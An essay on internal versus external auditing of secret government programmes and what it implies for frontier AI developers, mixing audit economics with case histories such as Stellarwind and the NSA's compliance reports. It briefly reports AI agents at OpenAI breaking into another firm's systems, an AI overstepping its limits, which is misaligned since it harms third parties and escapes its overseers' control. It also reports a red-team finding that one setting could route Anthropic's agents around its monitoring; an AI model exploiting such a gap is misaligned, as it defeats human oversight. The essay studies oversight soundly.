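# Internal and external auditing of secret programmes, and what it implies for frontier AI developers

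## What it means to audit a secret programme

An audit is a check on someone's work by a person who did not do the work, for the benefit of someone who cannot check it alone. Accountants audit company accounts for shareholders, and national audit offices examine public spending for legislatures. Audits provide assurance, which is justified confidence that a claim is true.

Secrecy makes auditing harder. Governments run intelligence and weapons programmes that only people with a security clearance may know about. In the United States, a special access programme admits only named people who hold the right clearance. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, also keep much of their work from outsiders. The people best placed to check such secret work already have access to it, and most of them work for the organisation they would be checking.

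Internal audit is a check on an organisation's controls by people it employs or hires, who report to its own leadership or board. (A control is any step that manages a risk, such as a rule that two people must approve a payment.) The auditors can come from outside the organisation. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole internal audit function in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024 (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). It was internal audit throughout, because the auditors worked for the bank's own board.

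External oversight is scrutiny by a body the organisation does not control, such as a legislature, court, regulator or national audit office. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the plant's owner cannot remove them.

The confidential third-party audit lies between the two. Outsiders examine non-public information and agree to limits on what they may disclose. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, finished three weeks inside the AI developer Anthropic, trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. METR (2026) gave the resulting 26-page report to Anthropic and a redacted copy to only some of its own staff. More detailed findings became public in May. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues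 (2026) want audits of this general kind to become normal for AI. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

### The three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, sorts the checks inside an organisation into three lines. The first line is the operating staff, who make the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is the specialists in risk, compliance, security and quality, who advise the operating staff, monitor them and sometimes challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board. The institute reissued the model in July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the core structure as unchanged.

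The third line differs from the first two in its distance from management. In the earlier version of the model, the IIA makes the board responsible for hiring and firing the chief audit executive, approving and funding the audit plan, and meeting the auditor without managers present. Internal auditors must also decline to vouch for anything they run or recently ran. Second-line staff, according to the IIA, are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

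An AI company's safety team normally belongs to the second line. It tests a model, advises on whether to release it and often helps to build the protections around it. This work is not internal audit in the profession's sense, and calling both "internal" hides the difference. Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that AI developers should create a proper third line. Schuett also conceded that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise when a practice isn't working.

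In the three lines model, the ordinary reporting line ends at the board. Regulators and outside auditors only provide additional assurance in the model, so if the board itself is the problem, an internal auditor has no one higher to report to within that line.

### Five questions to ask of any auditor

Auditors fall at many points between fully internal and fully external, depending on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them, what they may see, whom they report to, and what they may publish.

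| Auditor | Appoints and dismisses | Pays | May see | Reports to | May publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | The President (with Senate consent to appointments) or the agency head | Congress | The agency's records, by legal right, with a national-security exception | The agency head and Congress | Most audit reports; the CIA's inspector general has no duty to publish |
| Parliamentary committee | The legislature | The legislature | What the law and the executive let it see | The legislature | What secrecy rules allow |
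| Accounting firm supplying internal audit | The client | The client | What the engagement covers | The client's board | Normally nothing |
| Embedded evaluator | Its own organisation picks the person; the developer decides whether to admit them | Depends on the agreement | Up to what an employee in a similar job sees | The developer, and often the public | A report, after the developer has asked for removals |

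The inspector general, a US official placed inside an agency to audit and investigate it, is the hardest of these to classify as internal or external. *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) sets out the legal position. Congress created the office to remove a conflict of interest that arose when an agency's audit unit reported to the official whose programmes it audited. The Inspector General Act of 1978 took auditing out of that official's control but kept it inside the agency.

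There were 70 such offices in July 2026. The President appoints the inspector general in half of them, with the Senate's consent, and the head of the agency appoints the inspector general in the other half. Among the intelligence agencies, the President appoints the inspectors general of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites, while the heads of the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency appoint their own.

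Whoever appoints an inspector general can generally also dismiss them. In most cases the law requires 30 days' written notice to both houses of Congress, with a "substantive rationale"; for the CIA's inspector general the notice goes only to the intelligence committees. Early in 2025 President Trump removed 18 inspectors general without giving this notice. A court agreed that this was improper but did not reinstate them at that stage of the case, because the President could have removed each of them lawfully by giving notice and waiting 30 days. The notice rule therefore delays a dismissal and draws attention to it, but does not give inspectors general security of tenure.

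Inspectors general in the executive branch draw up their own budget estimates, and Congress is supposed to see their figure alongside the President's. Those in the larger agencies also have a separate appropriation, so an agency head cannot easily divert their funds. Inspectors general have direct access to agency records and can issue subpoenas. An agency head can forbid an audit only in some cases, on national-security grounds, but this exception matters for secret programmes. The CIA's inspector general must, however, tell Congress twice a year whether access has been full and direct.

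Inspectors general send their reports to the agency head first. The head must forward regular reports to Congress within 30 days, and may add comments but not change them. The head must forward a report of a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem within seven days. Most inspectors general must also post their audit reports online within three days of finishing them, but the inspectors general of the CIA and of the intelligence community as a whole need not. These are the formal rules, but the Congressional Research Service notes that inspectors general vary widely in how they interpret and use these powers.

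A parliamentary committee looks like a clear case of external auditing, since the agency doesn't choose its members or pay its staff. But the committee learns about a secret programme largely from the executive that runs it, and secrecy rules limit what members can repeat even to other legislators. State bodies that examine AI can also be independent of the developer but lack access. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release.

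An accounting firm can serve as an internal or external auditor, and the client pays it in either case. When it supplies internal audit, it works for the client's board. When it audits the annual accounts, it signs an opinion for investors to rely on and must follow US independence rules. It must disclose in writing every relationship that might reasonably bear on its independence, and its senior audit staff must wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the client.

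An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports and that developers get only a narrow right of redaction, which lets them have information removed before publication. In practice, evaluators negotiate their access and rights with each developer.

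An audit's label is a poor guide to the assessor's independence or access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audit practice in which many assessments called "external" were hybrids. The developer chose the assessor, paid for the work and set its scope, and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. This may be the worst arrangement, because the assessor can be as dependent on the developer as an internal auditor while seeing much less.

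### Why the programme is secret

The reason for secrecy affects which auditors are possible. When the reason is national security, the law determines who may see the information, and a private promise of confidentiality cannot replace a clearance. Most independent experts therefore cannot take part at short notice, and almost none of the detail can be published. But the law does not exclude all outsiders. Legislators and judges can hear secret evidence, and even people without clearance can enter US facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence if they surrender their electronic devices and cleared staff escort them throughout.

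Commercial value is a narrower reason for secrecy, since the information only has to be kept from competitors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe auditors asking for deeper access to models and companies resisting, citing trade secrets and privacy. Trade secrecy rules out publishing the recipe or using an auditor who also works for a rival. It is a weak argument for excluding all outside auditors, because ordinary contracts can prevent most of the harm by requiring non-disclosure, company-owned laptops and a waiting period before the auditor may join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues observe that, with strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might carry fewer secrets to rivals than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join one immediately.

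Some information is dangerous because it helps others do harm, such as a method for making a pathogen more lethal or a working description of how to evade a security monitor. The risk is much the same whether or not the reader is a competitor. The details must not be published, and even trustworthy outsiders with access should be few, because each additional reader adds some risk. The auditor can usually still publish a conclusion. The need for secrecy can also be temporary. For example, METR's evaluator found that changing one setting could route the traffic of Anthropic's agents around the company's monitoring, and a flaw like that is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it.

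A single document can contain all three kinds of secret, along with merely embarrassing material that has no claim to protection. One advantage of confidential audit is that an auditor who has read both the full and redacted versions can tell which of these was removed, while someone who reads only the redacted version cannot. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, and METR (2026) judged the company's redactions against four criteria.

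### What there is to audit at an AI developer

A frontier AI developer's safety process starts with tests. Staff, sometimes with outside help, check whether a model could assist with biological weapons or break into computer systems, and whether it deceives its users or overseers. The developer then adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters out dangerous outputs, monitors AI agents, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves who could copy them.

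A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one, and each keeps some discretion over outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A risk report is the developer's own written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are. Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. The earlier decision about whether staff may use it inside the company can matter as much, because a model can do damage before any customer sees it.

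Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits of this process into audits of the model, the technical systems around it, and the governance of both. Testing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date fastest. Reviewing governance is cheap and its findings stay current longer, but it can miss what is happening on the machines. For example, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers still got in through known, unpatched vulnerabilities.

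### A substitute for what, and for whom?

Whether internal audit can replace external oversight depends on which function of oversight is meant. Oversight finds faults and gets them fixed, shows outsiders whether an organisation's claims are true, and can impose consequences on the people responsible. An internal auditor with good access and long experience of the organisation might be better than any outsider at finding faults and still have no power to punish a chief executive.

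These jobs also serve different people. Internal audit, which the IIA describes as the board's "eyes and ears", may serve a board well when it wants to know whether its controls work. An insurer or a legislator wants to know, among other things, whether the board is telling the truth. An auditor whom the board can dismiss provides only weak evidence of that, even if the auditor is honest, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work.

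The comparison also needs a realistic version of external auditing, since a regulator with full access and plenty of experts is often unavailable. The alternative may be a committee that knows only what the executive has chosen to tell it, or a visit like the one to OpenAI in summer 2026, after the company's AI agents had broken into another firm's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. So the question is whether insiders can do a given job for a given beneficiary as well as the outside scrutiny that secrecy allows, and how much of any shortfall an outsider sworn to confidentiality can make up.

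## Theory: what an auditor can find and is free to report

DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, count this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other is from DeFond and Zhang's *A review of archival auditing research* (2014), which defines higher audit quality as greater assurance that the financial reporting is good.

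DeAngelo's definition is more useful for secret programmes because it separates an auditor who misses the breach from one who finds it and keeps quiet. Better access helps only the auditor who misses it. DeFond and Zhang add that audit quality depends partly on the audited organisation's own systems, which matters under either definition because even an excellent auditor will struggle with a programme that keeps few records.

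### Finding, reporting and getting action

When an auditor reports a breach at a listed company, investors, lenders and regulators can all read the report and respond. In a secret programme, the report may go to one official who has no power over the programme, or even to the person who ordered the breach. The definition therefore needs a third factor, the chance that the report reaches someone able and willing to act:

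chance that a breach leads to action = F × R × A

F is the chance that the auditor finds the breach, if there is one. R is the chance that the auditor reports the breach after finding it. A is the chance that the report reaches someone who can and will act. Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding, so F × R × A is exactly the chance that all three steps succeed when there is a breach.

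The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. They are for a case where internal auditors know the programme well but answer to its leadership, while outside auditors bound by confidentiality see less but can speak more freely and can report to someone beyond the board.

| Arrangement | Working (F × R × A for a single auditor) | Chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit alone | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
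| Confidential outsiders alone | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Both, if their failures are independent | 1 − 0.80 × 0.64 | 0.49 |

When an organisation has both internal and external auditors, a breach escapes only if both fail. Adding external auditors to internal audit more than doubles the chance of catching a breach, and adding internal audit to external auditors raises it from 0.36 to 0.49. So on these numbers, an organisation that has one kind of audit still gains from adding the other.

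But the result of 0.49 holds only if the two groups fail independently, which is doubtful when outsiders see only what insiders select. Suppose first that the insiders are honest and hand over everything that worries them. Neither group can then catch the 20% of breaches that the insiders missed. Among the other 80%, internal audit leads to action a quarter of the time and the outsiders 36% of the time, so the combined figure is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.42.

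Now suppose that the insiders hand over only what they would have been willing to report themselves, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of breaches. Within this group, internal reports lead to action half the time and the outsiders do as well as before, so the total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.64), or about 0.27. Adding outsiders now gains 7 percentage points instead of 29. Even perfect outsiders could not raise the total above 0.40. If the organisation dropped internal audit and relied on outsiders who saw only this selection, the total would be 0.14, which is worse than internal audit alone.

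The outsiders' right to choose what they examine may therefore matter more than how many documents they receive. An outsider who reads a thousand pages the programme chose can be less able to judge it than one who reads fifty pages picked at random.

### Why an auditor might keep quiet

DeAngelo traced the pressure on auditors to the way they compete for clients. *On the economics of product differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out the argument. An auditor learns a client's business over time, so later audits cost less than the first. Competing auditors bid below cost to win a new client, expecting to recover the loss from later profits. The client then has leverage, because the auditor loses those profits if the client leaves. But the auditor also risks losing other clients, who may leave if they learn that it covered up for one of them. Larger firms have more of this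 other business to lose, so DeAngelo concluded that they are more independent.

Simunic and Stein called the argument "essentially mechanistic" and pointed out that nobody had shown empirically that auditing has a significant learning curve. They also found the link between an auditor's size and its chance of discovering a breach very vague.

Even so, if the argument is roughly right, auditors of secret programmes have less reason to report what they find. An internal auditor has only one client. An outside evaluator of frontier AI has only a few, because there are few frontier developers. And the fear of losing other clients deters a cover-up only if those clients are likely to hear about it, which secrecy makes less likely.

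In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in a journal in 1986, the economist Jean Tirole models the bargain between a supervisor and the agent being supervised. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, employs the agent to do the work and the supervisor to watch the agent. Output depends on the agent's effort and on how easy the job is, neither of which the principal can observe directly. When the job is easy, the agent would like to pretend it is hard and do less work for the same pay. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how easy the job is, and can hide this proof but not forge it. The agent therefore has a reason to pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

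A simplified version of the supervisor's choice, with an added term for the risk of exposure, looks like this. The supervisor reports if

W ≥ kG − dP

W is the reward that the principal offers for a report, and G is what the agent gains from silence. Some of that gain is lost in arranging and hiding the deal, so only a fraction k reaches the supervisor. The last term is the chance d that someone exposes the deal, multiplied by the supervisor's penalty P. At some cost, the principal can respond by paying supervisors more for bad news or by changing the agent's contract so that silence is worth less. The payment to the supervisor need not be money. In a real programme it could be a promotion, a good next posting or pleasant relations with people the auditor sees every day.

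Secrecy makes this kind of collusion easier, because the same few people work together for years and can return favours slowly, through decisions that look like ordinary management (a higher k). It also makes collusion harder to detect, because few people know enough to notice that a finding is missing, and no journalist or rival can compare the audit report with the facts (a lower d). Secrecy law, which is not in the model, also discourages reporting. It punishes unauthorised disclosure, so an auditor who isn't sure who may hear a finding has a respectable reason to say nothing.

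*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who accepts a payment to stop looking. This collusion lowers F instead of R and leaves even less trace, because there is no suppressed finding for anyone to discover. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this risk if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Supervision of a compartmented weapons programme or a large AI training run seems unlikely to meet that condition.

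Punishing the manager more harshly can make collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, show that a heavier penalty raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor. In the terms above, the penalty increases G. Their model includes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and external auditors, who cost money but never collude. They assume that external auditors are honest, so the model is not evidence that real ones are. An outside firm that hopes for next year's contract also has something to gain from silence. Researchers have since run experiments to measure how much it matters who pays the auditor.

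Supervision can still be useful when collusion is possible. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, Kessler (2000) studied a supervisor who monitors the agent's effort. She found that the possibility of collusion doesn't raise the principal's costs if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, which others can verify. Baliga, an economist at Northwestern University, found that a supervisor can be worth employing even when the information is "soft", or unverifiable, and all three parties can collude.

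Secrecy can turn hard information into soft information. A classified log is hard evidence for a reader with the right clearance, but soft evidence for a legislator who hears only that "the inspector found a serious problem". The programme's manager can then deny that the problem is serious, which lowers A even if the auditor is honest. A confidential outsider can help by reading the log and vouching for the finding, if the legislator trusts the outsider.

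### The case for insiders

In the example, F was 0.8 for insiders and 0.5 for outsiders, but the true gap could be much wider. Someone who has spent years in a programme knows which logs exist, which team's figures always arrive late and what a normal week looks like. Outsiders can't ask for a file they don't know exists. Insiders also know which official rules people really follow, which may be the most useful thing for an auditor to know and the least likely to be written down.

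Internal auditors are also there all the time. For example, if an insider's monthly check has a 15% chance of catching a certain fault, twelve independent checks have an 86% chance of catching it over a year, compared with 50% for an outsider's annual visit that is better at finding it. The advantage depends on the checks being independent, because an auditor who looks in the same wrong place every month will miss the fault every time. An insider can also object before a launch or deployment, when changes are easier to make, while an annual visitor may arrive after the damage.

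Staff may also be more candid with insiders. An engineer might mention a half-formed worry to a colleague but hesitate to tell an external auditor whose notes could end up with a regulator. If staff expect every conversation to become evidence, they may start bringing lawyers, and the auditor will learn less from each interview. Insiders can also get small problems fixed with a phone call and no formal report, but F × R × A leaves out this advantage.

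Insiders who already hold the secret can check the work without adding to the number of people who know it. If each extra reader had a 1% chance of leaking, twenty extra readers would create an 18% chance of at least one leak. For a pathogen design or the identity of an agent abroad, that risk might outweigh the audit's benefit. The formula leaves this risk out. People running a programme who fear leaks will also show outsiders less, which lowers the outsiders' F. This argument for using insiders is weaker for information that needs to stay secret only briefly, and weaker still where the organisation's staff move freely to competitors.

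Knowledge also brings influence. Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. A board or a minister may have the right to stop a programme and still approve whatever the best-informed person recommends. A respected internal auditor can be that person, while an outsider with a stronger mandate who knows less about the details might be easily persuaded to drop a concern. But the best-informed person is often the programme's manager, who then has this advantage over internal and external auditors alike.

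Internal audit would match the outsiders' 0.36 in the example if R × A rose from 0.25 to 0.45, for instance with R at 0.75 and A at 0.6. This may be achievable, and proposals for internal audit at AI companies would give the auditor a direct line to the board to help achieve it. So the ranking in the table doesn't always hold, and a well-protected internal auditor can outperform a poorly informed outsider.

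Still, most of the insiders' advantages raise F, and the case for outsiders rests mainly on R and A. Some of these advantages may lower R. The colleagues who speak freely to an internal auditor are often friends, and reporting a friend is unpleasant. Long experience can also make a bad practice look normal, which lowers F for the faults that everyone in the programme has come to accept.

### Comfort without checking

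The accounting scholar Michael Power doubts that audits of any kind find as much as people suppose. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Power (1999) argues that auditing spread because of political demands for accountability that audits are not well suited to meet. Organisations respond by formalising their work to make it auditable. The auditor then checks the formal system of controls, often without looking closely at the underlying work, and everyone feels reassured.

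In the formula, this is a claim that F is much lower than it looks. If F for the confidential outsiders were 0.1 instead of 0.5, their chance of producing action would fall from 0.36 to about 0.07, even if they were just as willing to report and their readers just as powerful. The public would have no easy way to notice. DeAngelo's definition concerns quality as the market judges it, and the market can be wrong. Simunic and Stein describe earlier work by Dopuch and Simunic, who argued that an auditor's credibility must rest on something visible, such as the firm's name, because the details of the examination are not disclosed. In a secret programme, even more of those details stay hidden.

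Simunic and Stein treat an auditor's name as evidence that changes a reader's estimate of the chance of a serious error, but the reader can misjudge how much to change it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious breach, and an audit then raises no alarm. If the audit had a 0.36 chance of raising an alarm when there was a breach, the reader should lower the estimate to about 22%. If that chance was 0.07, the estimate should fall only to about 28%. The reader sees the same clean result in both cases and may be equally reassured.

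Power's objection also applies to internal auditors, who can spend the year ticking boxes too, though it may apply more to outsiders, who depend more on documents. The formula takes the breach as given, so it doesn't cover Power's argument that audits impose their own values on the organisation and often have harmful side effects. Staff may neglect the work itself to produce records that look good to an auditor, and so make breaches more likely. Audits can also make breaches less likely, if people behave better because they expect someone to check. Theory can't settle which effect is larger.

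It does suggest measuring F directly to tell a ritual from a real check. An organisation can plant known faults in its own systems, without telling the auditors, and count how many they find. METR's evaluator did something similar at Anthropic by attacking the monitoring systems instead of only reading about them. The test works for both internal and external auditors, and the organisation can publish how many planted faults the auditors caught without revealing what the faults were.

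## Case histories of secret government programmes checked from inside

### The surveillance programme of 2001

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to run a new programme, code-named Stellarwind, without court orders. The NSA collected calls and messages into and out of the United States when one party appeared to have links to al-Qaeda. It also collected bulk records of Americans' phone calls, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The law at the time required a warrant from a special court for most interception of this kind.

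The NSA's general counsel learned of the programme on the first day, and a lawyer on the general counsel's staff did most of the early oversight. The inspector general's office learned of it in August 2002, ten months later. The White House decided who could know, and the general counsel recalled that the President would not allow anyone to brief the inspector general sooner. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, thought a briefing would have been inappropriate before operations had settled down, and remembered having to argue for the briefing with the White House.

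Joel Brenner, the inspector general from 2002 to 2006, described this access in *Reflections on the IG's Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*. Hayden let him read the President's authorisations but told him not to copy them. Brenner copied them anyway and kept the copies in a safe, because he didn't think he could oversee a programme without a record of its terms. He never saw the Justice Department's opinion that the programme was legal, and neither did Hayden or the NSA's general counsel.

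Brenner's team, at first only three people, started work while the programme was running, in case nobody kept the data for a later audit. They demanded written rules that they suspected did not exist, because asking was the best way to get someone to write them. The programme's manager stalled. Brenner went to the programme's offices and told the staff that the secret would come out one day, and that they would then have to prove they had followed the President's orders exactly. By his account, cooperation improved sharply from that day. An outsider who visited once a year would probably not have been able to do this.

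Over the life of the programme, the inspector general's office carried out three investigations and ten reviews. In 2005 it compared the phone numbers and addresses that managers had approved with those the NSA was actually monitoring, and found mismatches. Some numbers and addresses had stayed on the list after analysts dropped them, and others were there because of typing errors. In 2006 the office checked a random sample of the targets inside the United States and found no errors. It concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of these targets had the required link to terrorism. A random sample of 59 with no errors is enough to support a claim like that, which still allows for up to one target in 20 to lack the required link.

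All of this work tested whether the NSA obeyed the President's authorisations, not whether the authorisations were legal. Brenner believed the programme violated the surveillance law on its face, but he saw his duty as overseeing it.

The legal review had depended on one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, whose supervisor did not know about the work and later learned of it from the press. When other lawyers gained access in 2003, they found that Yoo had described some of the activities inaccurately. He had also left out a provision that allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggested that Congress meant the ordinary limits to apply in wartime. Several senior officials nearly resigned in March 2004 over the dispute that followed, and the White House agreed to modify the programme. Insiders did find the most serious fault and get the programme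 changed, but it took more than two years. The White House wanted these lawyers' approval, which gave them more leverage than an auditor would have had.

The New York Times revealed part of the President's Surveillance Program in December 2005. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the programme, and they published a summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of Inspectors General, 2009). The NSA's inspector general found no evidence of intentional misuse. The Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on one lawyer to assess the programme's legality "extraordinary and inappropriate" and concluded that the White House's limits on access to the programme had undermined the legal review.

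The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people, but Yoo and four other former senior officials, including former attorney general John Ashcroft, declined or did not reply. Without Ashcroft's account, the reviewers couldn't establish how hard he had pressed for more lawyers. The CIA's inspector general couldn't judge how useful the programme had been to the agency, which had not routinely recorded whether the information helped. Alberto Gonzales, the former White House counsel, told the reviewers that the attorney general's approval also had political value in case Congress or an inspector general looked into the programme later. This fits Power's worry that organisations produce paperwork to satisfy auditors.

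The full report remained secret, but the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) released a partly declassified version after The New York Times sued. *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (Noble, 2015) covered the release in April 2015. The press had already published the NSA Inspector General's *Draft NSA IG Report* (2009) in June 2013.

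### The NSA's count of its own mistakes

The NSA's "internal audit" of May 2012, as newspapers called it, was a quarterly report from a compliance office to the head of the agency's signals intelligence directorate. Because the compliance office wrote it, rather than the inspector general, it was second-line work in the three lines model. The NSA (2012) recorded 865 incidents in the first three months of 2012 and 2,776 over twelve months. An incident was any case in which staff or systems collected, searched, kept or shared protected communications against the rules.

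Many of the incidents were hard to avoid. The largest group involved foreign targets whose phones turned up inside the United States, where stricter rules applied. The compliance staff attributed the latest rise in incidents to this group and suggested that Chinese travel for the Lunar New Year might be the cause. Other incidents were more serious, and a single incident could involve many records. In one, a technical server had apparently kept 3,032 files of call records beyond a five-year limit.

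The report is fairly good evidence that internal checks can find errors. Automated alerts caught 553 of the 865 incidents, and human auditors found 70 of the 115 improper database searches. Staff also frankly recorded the causes, including carelessness and poor training.

The NSA's audit of its privacy violations gave people outside the agency very little assurance. It became public only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it to The Washington Post. Gellman (2013), in *NSA broke privacy rules thousands of times per year, audit finds*, reported that the audit counted violations only at the NSA's headquarters and other sites in the Washington area. Three officials told him that the full number would be substantially higher. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had no copy of the audit until the newspaper asked her staff about it. Other senior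 lawmakers learned of it from the news, according to MPR News' *New NSA revelations stir congressional concern* (2013).

John DeLong, the NSA's director of compliance, replied the same day in a call with reporters, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published as *Press Briefing* (2013). DeLong said that none of the mistakes was wilful, and that overseers received much of the same information in other forms. He also compared about 100 improper searches with 20 million searches a month, an error rate of 0.0005%. The 115 improper searches took place over three months, so his figures give a lower rate of about 0.0002%. But this rate counts only the errors that somebody noticed. A random sample of searches, or a test with planted errors, would have given a better estimate of the true rate.

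It is hard to tell how much the official overseers knew. The NSA also reported violations to the President's Intelligence Oversight Board, in documents such as the *FY2012 2Q IOB Report*, which the agency released in December 2014 during a lawsuit. The blog emptywheel found in *The NSA's Funny Numbers, Again* that the NSA had described only 163 violations in depth to the board, against 865 in the internal report for the same quarter. The redacted passages in the report to the board may cover many of the rest in bulk.

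Some errors never entered the reporting system. Gellman described a 2008 programming error that confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and caused the NSA to intercept a "large number" of calls from Washington. The internal review of the error did not reach the oversight staff, and the NSA decided it had nothing to report because the error involved only records of calls, not their content.

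Legislators with access to classified briefings disagreed about how serious the violations were. Truthout's *Feinstein Defends Congress Intelligence Oversight Amid New Revelations* quotes Feinstein as saying that her committee had never found intentional abuse, though she thought it should do more to verify the NSA's reports independently. Two members of the same committee called the violations "just the tip of a larger iceberg" in the *Wyden, Udall Statement on Reports of Compliance Violations*. The number of recorded incidents can't settle the disagreement, because the NSA had quadrupled its oversight staff after serious violations in 2009, and a larger staff would probably find more incidents even if the number of mistakes stayed the same.

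### The A-12 and the reconnaissance office's money

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, was a special access programme. The GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in *Special Access Programs* (1989) that for several years the Pentagon had given Congress only selected information about the programme, sometimes leaving out even its funding.

The Navy signed a contract of more than $4 billion with McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics in January 1988. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the programme was in reasonable shape. About five weeks later the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the first flight date, exceed the contract's price ceiling and be unable to absorb the loss. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991. The resulting lawsuit lasted until 2014.

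The people who checked the A-12's costs did their job. A Navy inquiry led by Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, found that the contractors' monthly cost reports had pointed to large overruns and delays. Navy cost analysts had noticed this, and an analyst in the Pentagon's acquisition office had predicted an overrun of about $1 billion. But the programme's managers preferred more optimistic estimates, and officials above the analysts did not pass the warnings on to Cheney before he spoke to Congress. In the formula F × R × A, the chance of finding the fault was close to one, and the failure came after it was found.

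Secrecy probably made this worse, since few people outside the programme could read the cost reports and raise the alarm by another route. But secrecy may not have been the main cause. Beach thought the pressure to report good news was a cultural problem that went well beyond the Navy, and that pressure also affects open programmes.

Oversight of the National Reconnaissance Office suffered because hardly anyone had complete information about it. Its existence was secret until 1992. It answered to both the CIA and the Pentagon, each of which had an inspector general, and congressional committees approved its budget. During the early 1990s it built up a large reserve of unspent money. Satellites take years to build, launches slipped, and some satellites lasted longer than planned, so the office did not need all the money it had requested, but it kept asking for more.

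The first public reports, in September 1995, put the reserve at more than $1 billion. In February 1996 the CIA's director and the Secretary of Defense removed the office's two top officials. By that spring the estimate was about $4 billion.

There was no sign that anyone had stolen the money. Each satellite programme held its own reserve, and because the programmes were secret from one another, it was hard for anyone to add up the reserves. An auditor cleared for only one programme might have found its reserve reasonable. Such compartments lower F for insiders as well as outsiders, which weakens the usual assumption that an internal auditor knows the organisation.

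### Special access programmes compared with ordinary ones

The GAO's two reviews of the Pentagon's special access programmes are useful because they cover more than famous failures. For its 1989 report, the GAO examined about 30 programmes that it considered generally representative. It found that auditing had increased, with the number of Pentagon audit and inspection agencies reviewing such programmes growing from two to eight since 1978. But auditors still had trouble getting their staff admitted promptly. The Air Force and the Navy also failed to send required annual reports on security and auditing to the official meant to monitor them.

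The military services removed many contractors from the Pentagon's normal security inspections. The number of contracts that excluded the Defense Investigative Service rose from 63 in 1971 to 1,061 in 1987. The GAO recommended an annual report on organisations that broke the rules. The Pentagon preferred to report "as needed", but the GAO objected that years of missing reports showed this did not work.

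In *Defense Acquisition* (1992), the GAO compared secret acquisition programmes with ordinary ones. The Pentagon monitored the secret ones less well, with weaker controls over contracting, technical matters, internal communication and record-keeping. Yet both groups had similar cost increases, delays and performance problems. The GAO also found that the Pentagon had strengthened its oversight and was giving Congress adequate information.

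This counts against the view that weak monitoring must produce worse programmes. Perhaps the extra monitoring of ordinary programmes achieved little, or secret programmes had offsetting advantages, such as smaller teams and less interference. Poor records may also have hidden some of the secret programmes' problems from the GAO. The comparison covers only cost, schedule and performance, not illegality, which was the main issue with Stellarwind. It is still useful, because the individual scandals don't show how secret programmes compare with ordinary ones.

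### Disputes over inspectors general's access to records

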